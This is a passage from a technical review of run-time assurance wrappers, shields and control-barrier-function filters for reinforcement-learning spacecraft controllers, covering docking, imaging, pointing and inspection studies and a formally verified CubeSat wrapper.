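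For docking, Hamilton and colleagues compared switching and filtering wrappers, each with an explicit and an implicit monitor. They trained policies with PPO and with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience and encourages exploration. They then tested each policy in 100 runs with the wrapper on and 100 with it off. A policy that did much worse with the wrapper off had learned to rely on it.

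The table shows results for PPO policies docking in two dimensions, with three of the four wrappers. "No wrapper" means training with a penalty for breaking the speed limit. Activations are the number of time steps per run in which the wrapper intervened.

| Wrapper | Training method | Docked, wrapper on | Docked, wrapper off | Activations, wrapper on | Steps over the limit, wrapper off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
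| Implicit switching | No wrapper | 91% | 93% | 1 | 1 |
| Implicit switching | Silent replacement | 92% | 34% | 137 | 148 |
| Implicit switching | Replacement with a penalty | 73% | 46% | 108 | 148 |
| Explicit switching | No wrapper | 67% | 68% | 1 | 1 |
| Explicit switching | Silent replacement | 85% | 83% | 242 | 155 |
| Explicit switching | Replacement with a penalty | 88% | 89% | 1 | 1 |
| Explicit filtering | No wrapper | 68% | 69% | 135 | 1 |
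| Explicit filtering | Silent replacement | 96% | 23% | 288 | 127 |
| Explicit filtering | Replacement with a penalty | 93% | 80% | 199 | 153 |

Policies clearly came to rely on the wrapper when it silently replaced their actions during training. With the implicit switching wrapper, the docking success rate fell from 92% to 34% when the wrapper was turned off. With explicit switching, the success rate barely changed, but the spacecraft exceeded the speed limit for two-thirds of the run without the wrapper, which a test of docking alone would have missed.

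Hamilton and colleagues concluded that policies sometimes learn to rely on the wrapper, depending partly on the random seed, and that a penalty makes this less likely. The penalty worked very well with explicit switching and poorly with the other two wrappers in the table. They left the effect of the penalty's size to future work, but their results give some indication of it.

The penalty was only 0.001 for each activation and at least 0.1 for each step over the speed limit, compared with a reward of 1 for docking. The explicit switching wrapper seems to have let the spacecraft exceed the limit slightly while the wrapper was acting, because the silently trained policies scored −22.5 on average with 242 activations, or roughly −0.1 per activation. The implicit switching wrapper seems to have prevented speeding, because policies scored +2.0 with 137 activations. So under explicit switching,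 a policy in penalized training lost about 0.1 for most activations and learned to avoid them. Under implicit switching, it lost 0.001 per activation and continued to rely on the wrapper.

A penalty of 0.001 per activation is easy to outweigh, since it adds up to only 0.14 over 137 activations. The discount factor in these runs reduced the value of a reward to a third if it arrived 100 steps later, so a policy could gain by flying fast and letting the wrapper brake. With the implicit switching wrapper on, silently trained policies finished their runs in 483 steps on average, compared with 709 for policies trained without a wrapper.

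The three-dimensional results fit this explanation. The silently trained policies scored −33 under the implicit switching wrapper, so they must have been speeding. Policies trained with the penalty almost never activated the wrapper, and they docked in 89% of runs with it and 92% without it.

Differences between training methods are less certain than the drops within a row. The three "no wrapper" rows should be repeats of the same experiment, because none of those policies trained with a wrapper, yet their success rates with the wrapper off range from 68% to 93%. A gap of 20 percentage points between two methods could therefore be chance. The fall from 92% to 34% is much more certain, because it compares the same policies with the wrapper on and off.

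Hamilton and colleagues also tried recording the action that the wrapper imposed instead of the one the policy chose. PPO policies trained this way docked in at most 3% of runs. A likely reason is that PPO's update is designed for actions that the policy itself chose. Masking avoids this problem because the policy chooses from the allowed actions.

SAC policies almost never docked under any method. The reward had been designed with PPO in mind, so these runs say little about wrappers.

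Hamilton and colleagues recommend training without a wrapper and penalizing violations. If the training itself has to be safe, for example because it uses real hardware, they recommend letting the wrapper replace the policy's actions and adding a penalty.

### Penalties for an imaging satellite

In the August 2026 study, Quevedo Mantovani and Schaub compared ways of training and deploying shielded policies for an agile imaging satellite. Replacing unsafe actions and adding a penalty led to higher total reward in testing and fewer shield activations. The shielded satellites did about as well as the best unshielded ones and had fewer safety violations.

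The AVS Lab's example code, which appears to accompany this study, sets the penalty at 0.1 per activation. The average image earns a reward of about 0.5, so each activation cancels about a fifth of an image's reward. Half an hour of forced charging, at one activation per minute, cancels the reward from about six images. Relative to the main reward, this penalty is 200 times the activation penalty Hamilton and colleagues used.

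The penalty reduces activations and also increases the imaging reward, probably because it makes a good policy easier to find. In principle, the best policy under silent replacement takes just as many images as the best policy trained with a penalty. But under silent replacement, an override lowers the reward only through the images that the satellite misses because of it, and the learner has to separate that loss from everything else that affected the reward. With a penalty, the reward drops immediately. A policy that learns to charge when its battery is near the shield's threshold may also start charging a little earlier, perhaps over an ocean, where it misses nothing. The greedy policy in the 90-orbit tests lost images because it never did this.

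The comparison may have put masking at a disadvantage. According to the AVS Lab's code, policies trained with masking were tested under a shield that replaced actions. If those policies had not learned to propose charging during training, the shield would have overridden them often, and each override would have counted as an activation.

The code also sets the camera's pointing tolerance at about 2.3 degrees, instead of the 28 degrees listed in the 2025 paper. If the study used this setting, its finding that shielded satellites kept up with the best unshielded ones is stronger evidence that shields reduce imaging only slightly.

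When the Carruthers scheduler trained with penalties alone, it learned to delay the penalty by repeatedly choosing the 30-second "do nothing" action. The designers had to add a small penalty for doing nothing. The imaging satellite's actions also differ in length, from one minute to five. The AVS Lab's training code discounts rewards by elapsed time instead of by the number of decisions, so a policy cannot postpone a penalty in this way just by choosing shorter actions.

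### A proof that a filter need not reduce performance

A theoretical result supports silent replacement. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* that a policy trained with the right kind of filter, and with no penalty for activations, can do as well as the best safe policy. They use "filter" for any wrapper that overrides unsafe actions, including one that switches.

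The theorem starts from the largest safe set, written Ω*. It contains every state from which some choice of actions can avoid failure forever, much like the winning region of the 2018 shields. An action is safe if every possible outcome stays in Ω*. A perfect filter φ takes the state *s* and the proposed action *a*, and returns an action φ(*s*, *a*) such that

- φ(*s*, *a*) is always safe, and
- φ(*s*, *a*) = *a* whenever *a* is already safe.

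A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and no safe one. During training, the policy proposes *a*, the system executes φ(*s*, *a*), and the policy receives the reward for the executed action.

The filter executes only safe actions, whatever the policy proposes, so no filtered policy can earn more than the best safe policy. The best safe policy proposes only safe actions, which the filter leaves unchanged, so it earns the same reward with the filter on or off. The highest reward achievable with the filter on is therefore that of the best safe policy without it. Oh and colleagues also prove that training never leaves Ω*, and that a learning algorithm which converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter on.

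The theorem assumes that every run starts in Ω*, that the system's behavior and the filter do not change over time, and that rewards are bounded. The same filter must also stay on after training, so the theorem does not rule out a policy that relies on it. A docking policy that succeeds in 92% of runs with its wrapper and 34% without it does not contradict the theorem, which applies only to runs with the wrapper on. The theorem also does not limit how often the filter acts or how long training takes.

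Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot car with five random seeds per method. In one task the car drove to a goal while avoiding pillars, and in the other it circled quickly inside a square wall. One filter simulated a fallback manoeuvre before allowing each action, and it prevented every violation during training. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, but fewer than occurred without a filter. The filtered policies matched or beat ordinary SAC and a standard method that limits the expected number of violations.

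These were favorable conditions for a filter, because a stationary car is safe and the simulated fallback only has to bring it to a halt. A satellite always uses power, so its simulated fallback has to show that it can survive the coming eclipse.

### How far satellite shields are from perfect

A perfect filter allows no risk of failure. No action in Reed and colleagues' safety MDP met that standard, so in that model Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply.

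The handmade rule meets neither condition for a perfect filter. It lets some dangerous actions through, since a few satellites failed under it in the 90-orbit tests. It also blocks safe actions, such as a short downlink when the battery is just below the threshold, because it triggers regardless of the proposed action.

Shields that block safe actions reduce the highest achievable reward. In an extreme example, the implicit filtering wrapper in Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking experiments intervened at essentially every step. Policies trained without a wrapper docked in 80% of runs when run without one, and exceeded the speed limit for about one step per run. With this wrapper on, the same policies docked in 3% of runs. Policies trained under it, with or without a penalty, also docked in 3%.

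The reduction occurs whenever the shield is on in flight, however the policy was trained. The shield's conservatism is therefore not a reason to leave it out of training if the same shield is going to fly. Training with the shield could find any policy that training without it could find, so it should do at least as well, given enough training and a reward that matches the goal.

### Why the 2024 result was different

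In 2024, Reed and colleagues found that a policy trained under a shield completed fewer tasks than one that received the same shield only for testing. Both policies had the shield during the test, so its conservatism cannot explain the difference. Training under the shield must have produced a worse policy.

The reward may be part of the reason. Training rewarded a satellite for completing its image sequence quickly and then starting again, while the test measured only whether it completed the sequence once. But this mismatch applied to both policies.

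Reed and colleagues gave a better explanation, which is that activations carried no penalty. In states where the shield acted, many proposals led to the same action and reward, so the learner had little information about which to prefer. Under the theorem, the policy could still reach the best result eventually, but training was slower or stopped at a worse policy.

The length of training may also matter, though the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Oh and colleagues trained their filtered policies for 100,000 to 150,000 steps, which was enough for the robot car. Hamilton and colleagues trained with PPO for about a million steps on docking, and the AVS Lab's code specifies 20 million for the imaging satellite. None of these studies varied the penalty, the shield's conservatism and the amount of training separately on the same satellite.

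Reliance can be a problem even if nobody intends to switch the wrapper off. Oh and colleagues point out that engineers can build a filter once and use it for any number of policies, but a policy that relies on one filter may not work well with another. If operators lower the battery threshold after a year in orbit because the shield has proved too cautious, a policy that has always relied on the shield for charging will let the battery fall to the new threshold. A policy that learned to manage its own battery may behave almost as it did before.

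## Filters that adjust commands: pointing a camera and inspecting another spacecraft

An image scheduler's wrapper mostly switches to a fallback, but a filter can slightly adjust the torques and thrusts set by the controllers that carry out the scheduler's decisions. If a spacecraft is about to exceed a speed limit by a centimetre per second, for example, the filter can slightly reduce the thrust, whereas full braking would waste fuel and time.

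### Finding the nearest safe command

Most filters of this kind use control barrier functions. Engineers write each safety limit as a function *h* of the spacecraft's state, which is negative when the spacecraft breaks the limit and zero or positive otherwise. For a battery that must hold at least 20 Wh, *h* could be the stored energy minus 20 Wh. The filter restricts how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*),

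where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, for example a constant *k* times *h*. Far from the limit, *h* is large and may fall quickly. At the limit, *h* is 0 and may not fall at all, so the spacecraft cannot cross. A function qualifies as a control barrier function only if the spacecraft always has some command, within the power of its wheels and thrusters, that satisfies the inequality.

The filter then solves a small optimisation problem. Given the policy's command *u*_des, it finds the command *u* that

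minimises ‖*u* − *u*_des‖², subject to d*hᵢ*/d*t* ≥ −α(*hᵢ*) for every limit *i*.

If the policy's command already satisfies every inequality, the answer is that same command. Engineers call this design an active set invariance filter.

An invented example in one dimension shows it at work. A 12 kg spacecraft flies straight towards another one. Its thrusters deliver 1 newton, so it can speed up or brake at 0.083 m/s². At a distance of *d* metres, its speed must not exceed 0.2 + 0.01*d* metres per second, which is 1.2 m/s at 100 metres. If *v* is the closing speed and *a* the acceleration towards the other spacecraft, then

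*h* = 0.2 + 0.01*d* − *v*, and d*h*/d*t* = −0.01*v* − *a*.

With *k* = 0.1 per second, the inequality becomes *a* ≤ 0.1*h* − 0.01*v*. Suppose that the policy asks for an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² at a distance of 100 metres:

| Closing speed (m/s) | *h* (m/s) | Highest allowed acceleration (m/s²) | Command after the filter (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.076 | 0.050, unchanged |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
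| 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1.2 | 0 | −0.012 | −0.012, gentle braking |

A switching wrapper would have let the full 0.05 through almost until 1.2 m/s and then handed control to the fallback.

Within about 810 metres, the spacecraft can always obey the filter. Farther out, a spacecraft at its speed limit would have to brake harder than 0.083 m/s² to stay within the limit as it falls, so *h* would no longer be a control barrier function.

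A larger *k* makes the filter less cautious. With *k* = 1, it doesn't change this policy's commands until the spacecraft reaches 1.14 m/s, compared with 0.64 m/s for *k* = 0.1. But the inequality assumes that the filter checks continuously. If it checked only every ten seconds, a filter with *k* = 1 would let the policy's command through at 1.1 m/s, and the spacecraft would be moving at 1.6 m/s by the next check.

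In this example, thrust affects *h* at once. Torque affects a battery's stored energy less directly. It changes the turning rate, which changes the angle between the panels and the Sun, which changes how fast the battery charges, so the command first appears in the third derivative of the stored energy. High-order control barrier functions handle this by restricting each derivative in turn. The sequence starts with Ψ₁ = d*h*/d*t* + α₁(*h*) and Ψ₂ = dΨ₁/d*t* + α₂(Ψ₁) and continues until the command appears. The filter keeps the last expression in the sequence from going negative.

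### Four wrappers for one docking problem

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, built switching and filtering wrappers, each with an explicit and an implicit monitor, and tested all four combinations on the same problem. A 12 kg spacecraft started almost 10 km from another and had to approach it under a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The primary controller was conventional and ignored the limits, which made it a good test of the wrappers.

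| Wrapper | Behaviour near the speed limit | Relative computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit switching | holds the spacecraft at the limit | 1.00 |
| Explicit filtering | acts early, so the spacecraft never touches the limit | 3.25 |
| Implicit switching | switches rapidly back and forth | 11.31 |
| Implicit filtering | looks identical to explicit filtering | 13.33 |

The computing times are averages over 100 simulations, but the descriptions of behaviour come from plots of one simulation per wrapper. Dunlap and colleagues did not count interventions.

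Only the implicit switching wrapper chattered, meaning that it switched back and forth between its primary controller and its fallback, and the difference between the two wrappers' fallbacks probably explains why. The implicit wrapper's fallback steers towards a parking orbit, an ellipse around the other spacecraft that takes no fuel to maintain. When it takes over, the spacecraft slows down, the check passes, and the aggressive primary controller speeds it up again. The explicit wrapper's fallback applies exactly the thrust that keeps the spacecraft at its limit, so on this problem it works much like a filter. An explicit switching wrapper might well chatter too if its fallback turned the panels to the Sun.

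Implicit monitors were slow even though they predicted only five seconds ahead. One that protected a battery would have to predict through a whole eclipse, although it could use longer time steps.

Dunlap and colleagues recommend explicit monitors wherever engineers can define the safe set, and they recommend switching where computing power is scarce. For operational use they prefer filters, if the computer can run them.

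### Several pointing limits at once

*Run Time Assurance for Simultaneous Constraint Satisfaction During Spacecraft Attitude Maneuvering* (McQuinn, Hamilton and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a filter enforces several limits at once as a satellite turns. The simulated CubeSat has a camera on one face, an antenna on another and solar panels on a third. The camera must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun, and the antenna must point within 90 degrees of the Earth. The satellite must also keep one face below 10 °C and its battery above 1 kilojoule, turn at no more than 1 degree per second about each axis, and keep its wheels below 5,500 revolutions per minute.

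With an aggressive conventional controller and no filter, the satellite broke the turning limit within seconds. Its battery fell below the minimum after about 400 seconds and never recovered. With the filter on, the satellite stayed within every limit except the antenna limit, which it broke slightly.

McQuinn and colleagues then ran 5,000 simulations from random safe starting points, with no commands from a primary controller. The filter kept the satellite safe in all but 84 of them (98.32%). Among the failed runs, the camera pointed too close to the Sun in 51%, one wheel exceeded its limits in 48%, another wheel did so in 40%, and the battery fell too low in 38%. More than half of the failed runs broke several limits.

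Failures were more common when one of those two wheels started near its top speed. Such a wheel can still apply torque in one direction, by slowing down, but hardly any in the other. If the satellite needs torque in that other direction to turn its camera away from the Sun or its panels towards it, no command satisfies all the inequalities. Even if each limit has a valid control barrier function, the limits can be impossible to satisfy together. The same interaction can leave an imaging satellite with plenty of charge but no way to carry out its fallback.

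When the optimisation had no solution, the simulation passed the primary controller's command through unchanged, so the filter stopped protecting the satellite when the limits conflicted.

A slack variable gives the filter a better option. The optimisation becomes

minimise ‖*u* − *u*_des‖² + Σ *wᵢ*δ*ᵢ*², subject to d*hᵢ*/d*t* + α(*hᵢ*) ≥ δ*ᵢ*.

A negative δ*ᵢ* relaxes limit *i*, and a huge weight *wᵢ*, such as 10¹², ensures that the filter does this only as a last resort. Engineers give slack to the limits that matter least. McQuinn and colleagues gave it to the antenna limit because a satellite needs to face a ground station only at scheduled times. They did not count breaches of that limit as failures. When they moved the slack to the Sun limit in one example, the camera entered the forbidden zone.

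The battery limit is much easier to meet here than on an Earth-imaging satellite, because the simulated Earth never blocks the Sun and the 1-kilojoule reserve would run this 15-watt satellite for only about a minute. The simulations also had no sensor errors or outside disturbances.

### A learned pointing controller

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026) put a filter around a learned controller. The controller turns a satellite to a new orientation without pointing its camera into a cone around a bright object such as the Sun.

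They first tried to teach the policy to avoid the cone through the reward, which is called reward shaping. The penalty at each time step was 10 inside the cone, about 3 at 1 degree outside it, and about 0.03 at 5 degrees outside it. The policy received a bonus of 9 for each step within a quarter of a degree of the desired orientation. In training, the cone always lay across the shortest path.

They then ran the same policy in 10,000 simulations without a filter and 10,000 with one. They also tried a much more conservative filter setting.

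| | No filter | Filter | Conservative filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera entered the cone | 2.66% | 0% | 0% |
| Never settled on the target | 0.32% | 0.22% | 0.70% |
| Average time to settle | 27.81 s | 28.47 s | 37.21 s |
| Average pointing error | 0.08° | 0.08° | 0.08° |

With reward shaping alone, about one manoeuvre in 38 was still unsafe. The filter removed every violation without changing the pointing error, and it lengthened the average manoeuvre by two-thirds of a second, or about 2%.

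The two filters differ in how strongly they assume the satellite can brake. The filter, which Breeden and Panagou designed in earlier work, measures the camera's margin as *m* = cos θ_F − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the camera and the centre of the cone, and θ_F is the cone's half-angle. If the margin is shrinking at a rate *r*, the main condition is

*r*²/(2μ) ≤ *m*.

This is the stopping-distance formula for a car, with μ in place of the strength of the brakes. Yang and Ben-Larbi set μ to 0.0025, the largest value the design allows, and to 0.0001 for a conservative version. Dividing μ by 25 cuts the permitted rate of approach to a fifth, so the satellite moves slowly around the cone. Over 1,000 manoeuvres, the larger value would add 11 minutes and the smaller one 2.6 hours. For a satellite that photographs many targets a day, a badly tuned filter could lose far more images than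 a well-tuned one.

The runs that never settled need a different fix. Yang and Ben-Larbi checked each of those that remained under the first filter and found that the policy had caused the failure. It either stopped the satellite at the wrong orientation or swung it back and forth around that orientation. Neither behavior breaks a safety limit, so the filter did not intervene, but the satellite would still miss its picture.

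Zero violations in 10,000 runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true violation rate of up to 3 in 10,000. The filter's mathematics gives a stronger guarantee, but only if disturbances stay within the bounds that engineers enter, and these simulations had no disturbances. The simulations also used only one simplified satellite model, whereas the 2026 pointing test took place in orbit.

### Photographing another spacecraft

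In an inspection mission, a small spacecraft, here called the inspector, flies around a passive one, known as the chief, and photographs its surface to look for damage or plan a repair. Researchers at and around the US Air Force Research Laboratory have studied this problem in a series of papers.

Dunlap, Bennett and colleagues (2024), in *Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Spacecraft Inspection*, trained a network to control both the inspector's thrusters and its reaction wheels. They model the inspected spacecraft as a sphere with a 10-metre radius and 100 surface points, each weighted by importance. A point counts as inspected once it is sunlit and in the camera's view. The mission succeeds when the inspected points make up 95% of the total weight.

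The filter enforces these limits:

- The centres of the two spacecraft must stay at least 15 metres apart and no more than 800 metres.
- The speed limit falls with distance and is just under 1 m/s at 100 metres. Speed along any axis must not exceed 5 m/s.
- If the thrusters failed, the inspector must not drift into the chief within the next 500 seconds.
- The camera must point at least 40 degrees away from the Sun.
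- Temperature, battery charge and turning rate must stay within bounds.

All of these limits except the collision limit had slack. The policy chose a command every ten seconds, but the filter ran every second because checks ten seconds apart can miss a violation.

Dunlap and colleagues trained ten policies without the filter and ten with it, then tested each on the same 100 starting conditions:

| | No filter | Filter |
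|---|---|---|
| Share of the weighted surface inspected | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Time to finish | 3,031 s | 3,264 s |
| Fuel, as total change in speed | 10.9 m/s | 15.9 m/s |
| Time steps that broke any limit | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Time steps that broke the distance-based speed limit | 4.2% | 0.001% |
| Time steps closer than 15 metres | 0.14% | 0% |

Each run ended as soon as 95% of the surface had been inspected, so the share inspected could hardly have differed between policies. The filtered policies took 8% longer and used 46% more fuel than the unfiltered ones. With enough fuel for a total velocity change of 100 m/s, an inspector could complete six inspections with the filter, compared with nine without it.

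Dunlap and colleagues attribute the extra fuel use to the control needed to avoid unsafe states, but the way the policies were trained may also have contributed. Each policy was tested only in the configuration it had trained in, and the filtered ones had trained under silent replacement, which can teach a policy to keep issuing commands that the filter has to correct. Switching the filter on for the policies trained without it would separate the two effects.

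The filter also seems to have gone wrong in a few runs. The filtered inspectors exceeded 5 m/s along an axis in 0.06% to 0.08% of time steps, depending on the axis, whereas the unfiltered ones never did. The distance-based limit exceeds 5 m/s only beyond about 620 metres from the chief, and the filtered inspectors almost never broke that limit. Nearly all of the speeding must therefore have happened beyond that distance, even though every run started within 100 metres of the chief. Dunlap and colleagues attribute these violations to conflicts between limits. Their time and fuel figures exclude the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so a few runs like these would not affect those figures.

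Dunlap, Hamilton and Hobbs (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Scalable Multiagent Spacecraft Inspection*, trained teams of three inspectors under a similar filter, and all the teams completed the inspection. In the example they plot, each inspector used less than 2 m/s of fuel, and the team finished in just under 3,500 seconds. The reward penalised fuel five times as heavily as in the single-inspector study. Inspectors can therefore complete the task with little fuel under a filter, though the paper has no unfiltered teams for comparison.

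These results all come from simulation. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) ran learned inspection controllers and their wrapper on hardware, using drones that imitate the motion of spacecraft.

### When each inspector has its own filter

Several inspectors can share one central filter that sets all their thrusts together, or each can run its own. *Run Time Assurance for Autonomous Spacecraft Inspection* (Dunlap, van Wijk and Hobbs, 2023) compared the two arrangements with five inspectors and 2,000 random starting conditions. Each run lasted 500 seconds, with no commands from a primary controller. In the decentralized version, each inspector had the others' positions and speeds, but not the thrusts they were about to apply.

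The central filter kept every limit in all 2,000 runs. The separate filters did so in 90.95%, which means 181 failures.

A single limit caused all of them. It requires each inspector to stay where the Sun would not be in view if it turned its camera towards another inspector. The formula assumes that each inspector can use full thrust to stay out of the forbidden region. With five inspectors, one may have to avoid two such regions in different directions, and it cannot use full thrust for both. The other inspectors' filters have no information about this conflict and keep assuming full thrust is available, until one of the filters runs out of safe commands. A central filter takes all the limits into account and can have another inspector move instead.

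The limit on the distance between inspectors rests on a similar assumption. If *g* is the gap that remains before two inspectors are too close, and *a* is the strongest braking, they may approach each other at up to √(4*ag*). With *a* = 0.08 m/s² and a gap of 10 metres, that is 1.8 m/s. If both brake, they stop within the 10 metres. If one of them is using its thrust for something else, the other needs 20 metres to stop.

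This distance limit never failed in the tests. When Dunlap and colleagues removed the limit on pointing at other inspectors and repeated the same 2,000 runs, the separate filters succeeded in all of them. Other remedies are to relax the pointing limit only when necessary or to change α so that the filters react differently near it. A central filter avoids the problem but makes the inspectors depend on a common controller.

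The same study found that switching suits the fuel limit better than filtering does. The inspector may use only 20 m/s of delta-v in total, but a filter that restricted thrust to save fuel could no longer prevent collisions. The filter therefore enforces only the other limits, until a latched switch takes over before the fuel limit is reached. The switch steers the inspector into a parking orbit around the chief, where it stays without using fuel.

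### Correcting one thrust at a time

The inspector in *Autonomous Satellite Inspection in Low Earth Orbit with Optimization-Based Safety Guarantees* (Stephenson, Huterer Prats and Schaub, 2025) fires its thrusters briefly and then drifts, often for many minutes, whereas the Air Force inspectors thrust continuously. Its policy chooses the direction and size of each thrust and how long to drift afterwards.

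A control barrier function would not suit this well, because the inspector has no command to adjust while it drifts. The shield instead checks the whole path that would follow a thrust. If the policy proposes a change in velocity Δ*v*, the shield finds the smallest correction δ*v* such that, after a thrust of Δ*v* + δ*v*, the inspector

- does not need more thrust than it has,
- stays outside a keep-out sphere around the chief for a set period, and
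- then either repeats the same loop around the chief or drifts steadily away.

The last condition keeps the inspector safe even if it never fires its thrusters again. The calculation uses simplified equations of motion, so Stephenson and colleagues add a margin to the sphere to allow for air drag and the Earth's uneven gravity.

They tested one policy on the same 1,000 cases with and without the shield. The policy succeeded if it inspected at least 95% of the points on the chief that the Sun ever lights, within ten orbits and using no more than 10 m/s of delta-v.

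| | No shield | Shield |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection completed | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Collisions | 0.2% | 0% |
| Ran out of fuel | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| Ran out of time | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Average fuel | 2.8 m/s | 2.6 m/s |
| Average time | 3.2 orbits | 2.9 orbits |

With the shield, inspections were slightly more successful, slightly faster and used slightly less fuel, which surprised its designers. Failed inspections fell from 20 to 7, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than about 2% of the time. Preventing the two collisions accounts for only a small part of the fall. One possible reason for the rest is that the shield favours loops that stay near the chief, where the camera can see more. Both columns used the same policy and cases, so this comparison is better evidence of a wrapper's effect than the Air Force one.

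The shield changed 5.6% of the thrusts, usually by a very small amount. Only two unshielded runs ended in a collision, so Stephenson and colleagues conclude that most corrections enforced the stricter rule that the inspector must be safe if it drifts forever, rather than preventing a collision. Each check took about a second, a hundred times as long as the policy needed to choose the thrust, but thrusts were hundreds or thousands of seconds apart.

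Operators can enlarge the keep-out sphere without retraining the policy. In one example with a 100-metre radius, the inspector never entered the sphere, but the shield had to act more often because the policy had been trained only to avoid collisions.

In *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics* (2025), Stephenson and Schaub extend the shield to several inspectors and to chiefs in elliptical orbits. Every pair of spacecraft has its own keep-out region. Coordinating the inspectors may be easier than with continuous thrust, because each inspector's path is predictable between thrusts and the inspectors can share their plans.

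### How often and how much

A filter's activation rate alone is a poor measure of its effect, because the filter may change a command by only a tenth of a percent when it acts. A shield that replaces an imaging action with charging, by contrast, makes the satellite lose that action entirely.

Suppose two wrappers each make 100 checks, one second apart. One is a filter that reduces every acceleration by 0.001 m/s². The other is a switching wrapper that acts once, replacing an acceleration of 0.05 m/s² with full braking at 0.083 m/s². The filter has an activation rate of 100% and changes the spacecraft's speed by 0.1 m/s in total. The switching wrapper has an activation rate of 1% and changes it by 0.13 m/s.

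In the docking experiments of Hamilton and colleagues, the explicit filter intervened far more often than the switching wrappers did on policies trained without a wrapper, but it barely changed how often those policies docked. It intervened so often because it starts slowing a spacecraft well before the limit.

The number of filter activations also depends on how large a change to a command must be to count as one. Optimisation software may return a command that differs from the original only in the sixth decimal place, so researchers have to choose a threshold.

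Among the pointing and inspection studies, only the one by Stephenson and colleagues reports both how often the wrapper acted and how large its corrections were. They measure the size of a correction as the length of δ*v*, in metres per second, which engineers can compare directly with the fuel budget. Yang and Ben-Larbi report the torque used over a whole manoeuvre and the time it took, and the Air Force inspection studies report total fuel, average torque and mission time. These figures combine the filter's corrections with the policy's own actions.

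For imaging, the timing of a correction can matter more than its size. Reed and colleagues' simulations use a half-degree tolerance, so a filter that moved the camera by one degree during the exposure would spoil the picture. A 20-degree diversion in the middle of a slew might only delay the next picture by a few seconds.

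## A formally verified wrapper for a CubeSat, and how switching rules are proved

Simulated tests, like the transition probabilities behind the 2024 shields, only estimate how often a wrapper fails. For a simple enough wrapper, engineers can prove that it never breaks a given limit, whatever the controller inside it does. Gross, Clark and colleagues (2016) did this for a small satellite's wheel commands in *Formally Verified Run Time Assurance Architecture of a 6U CubeSat Attitude Control*. The proof took only seconds to compute, but it covers just a small part of what keeps a satellite safe.

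### Proving that the wheels stay within their limits

The satellite is a laboratory CubeSat of six ten-centimetre units at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, and it turns using four reaction wheels. Gross (2016), in *Evaluation of Verification Approaches Applied to a Nonlinear Control System*, a thesis, gives a fuller account. Two limits protect the wheel motors. If ψ is a wheel's speed, *a* the commanded acceleration and Δ*t* the time step, then at every step

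|*a*| ≤ 181.3 rad/s² and |ψ + *a*Δ*t*| ≤ 576 rad/s.

The second limit is 5,500 revolutions per minute. With four wheels, there are eight properties to prove.

The fallback is a conventional controller with a limiter on its output. The limiter caps each wheel's acceleration at the maximum and commands zero acceleration if the wheel would otherwise exceed its top speed. A decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, passes the primary controller's command only if it respects both limits for all four wheels. After a single command that breaks a limit, the module permanently locks out the primary controller, on the reasoning that it shouldn't be trusted until someone has reset or redesigned it.

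Gross verified the design one component at a time. Each component has an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs:

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary controller | nothing about how it works | both limits | not provable, as expected |
| Fallback | no wheel is already above its top speed | both limits | proved |
| Decision module | the same, and the fallback's commands respect both limits | both limits, whatever the primary controller commands | proved |
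| Whole wrapper | no wheel is already above its top speed | both limits | proved |

A program called a model checker searches for inputs that satisfy the assumption but break the guarantee, and returns either a counterexample or a proof that none exists. The model checker used here works by induction. It proves that the guarantee holds for the first few steps, and that whenever it holds for that many steps in a row, it also holds for the next. The decision module's second assumption is safe to make because the proof for the fallback establishes it.

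Gross used three tools at three stages of the design. SpeAR checked the written requirements in under a second, and AGREE checked a description of the architecture in about 16 seconds. Simulink Design Verifier verified the fallback and the decision module separately in the simulation model, but it could not verify the whole wrapper. The proof for the whole wrapper therefore applies only to the written design, and Gross left the flight code for future work.

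### What the proof leaves out

The proof is easy because a wheel that stops accelerating always stays within both limits. The fallback therefore always has a safe command, and the monitor only needs to check one step ahead instead of a whole eclipse.

This also means that a fallback that always commanded zero acceleration would pass the same proof, although it could never point the satellite anywhere. In one simulation, Gross replaced the primary controller with a program that steadily accelerated the wheels. The wrapper took over after 31 seconds, when the wheels reached top speed. By then the satellite was spinning at about 69 degrees per second but had broken neither limit. The fallback then stopped the spin and completed the planned turn.

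Gross wrote 13 requirements for the pointing system, including accuracy and settling time, and proved only the two wheel limits. The others depend on the nonlinear equations for how the satellite turns, which the tools could not analyse. Gross checked most of them in 257 simulated turns. Without its limiter, the conventional controller exceeded the acceleration limit in 63 of those turns.

Gross added the assumption about wheel speed to the proof after Simulink Design Verifier produced a counterexample in which a wheel was already spinning too fast. The assumption excludes that case, but Gross acknowledged that a fault could cause it. If a wheel were at 600 rad/s, one time step of full braking would still leave it above 576 rad/s, so the limiter, as the thesis describes it, would replace the braking command with zero and the wheel would keep spinning too fast.

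Gross also assumed perfect sensors, no faults and no outside torques, and simulated the controller and the satellite with the same time step. Gross warns that sampling delays on real hardware could let a wheel exceed the speed limit. If a wheel at full acceleration received its stop command a tenth of a second late, it would overshoot by 18 rad/s, or about 3%.

### Six conditions for a safe wrapper

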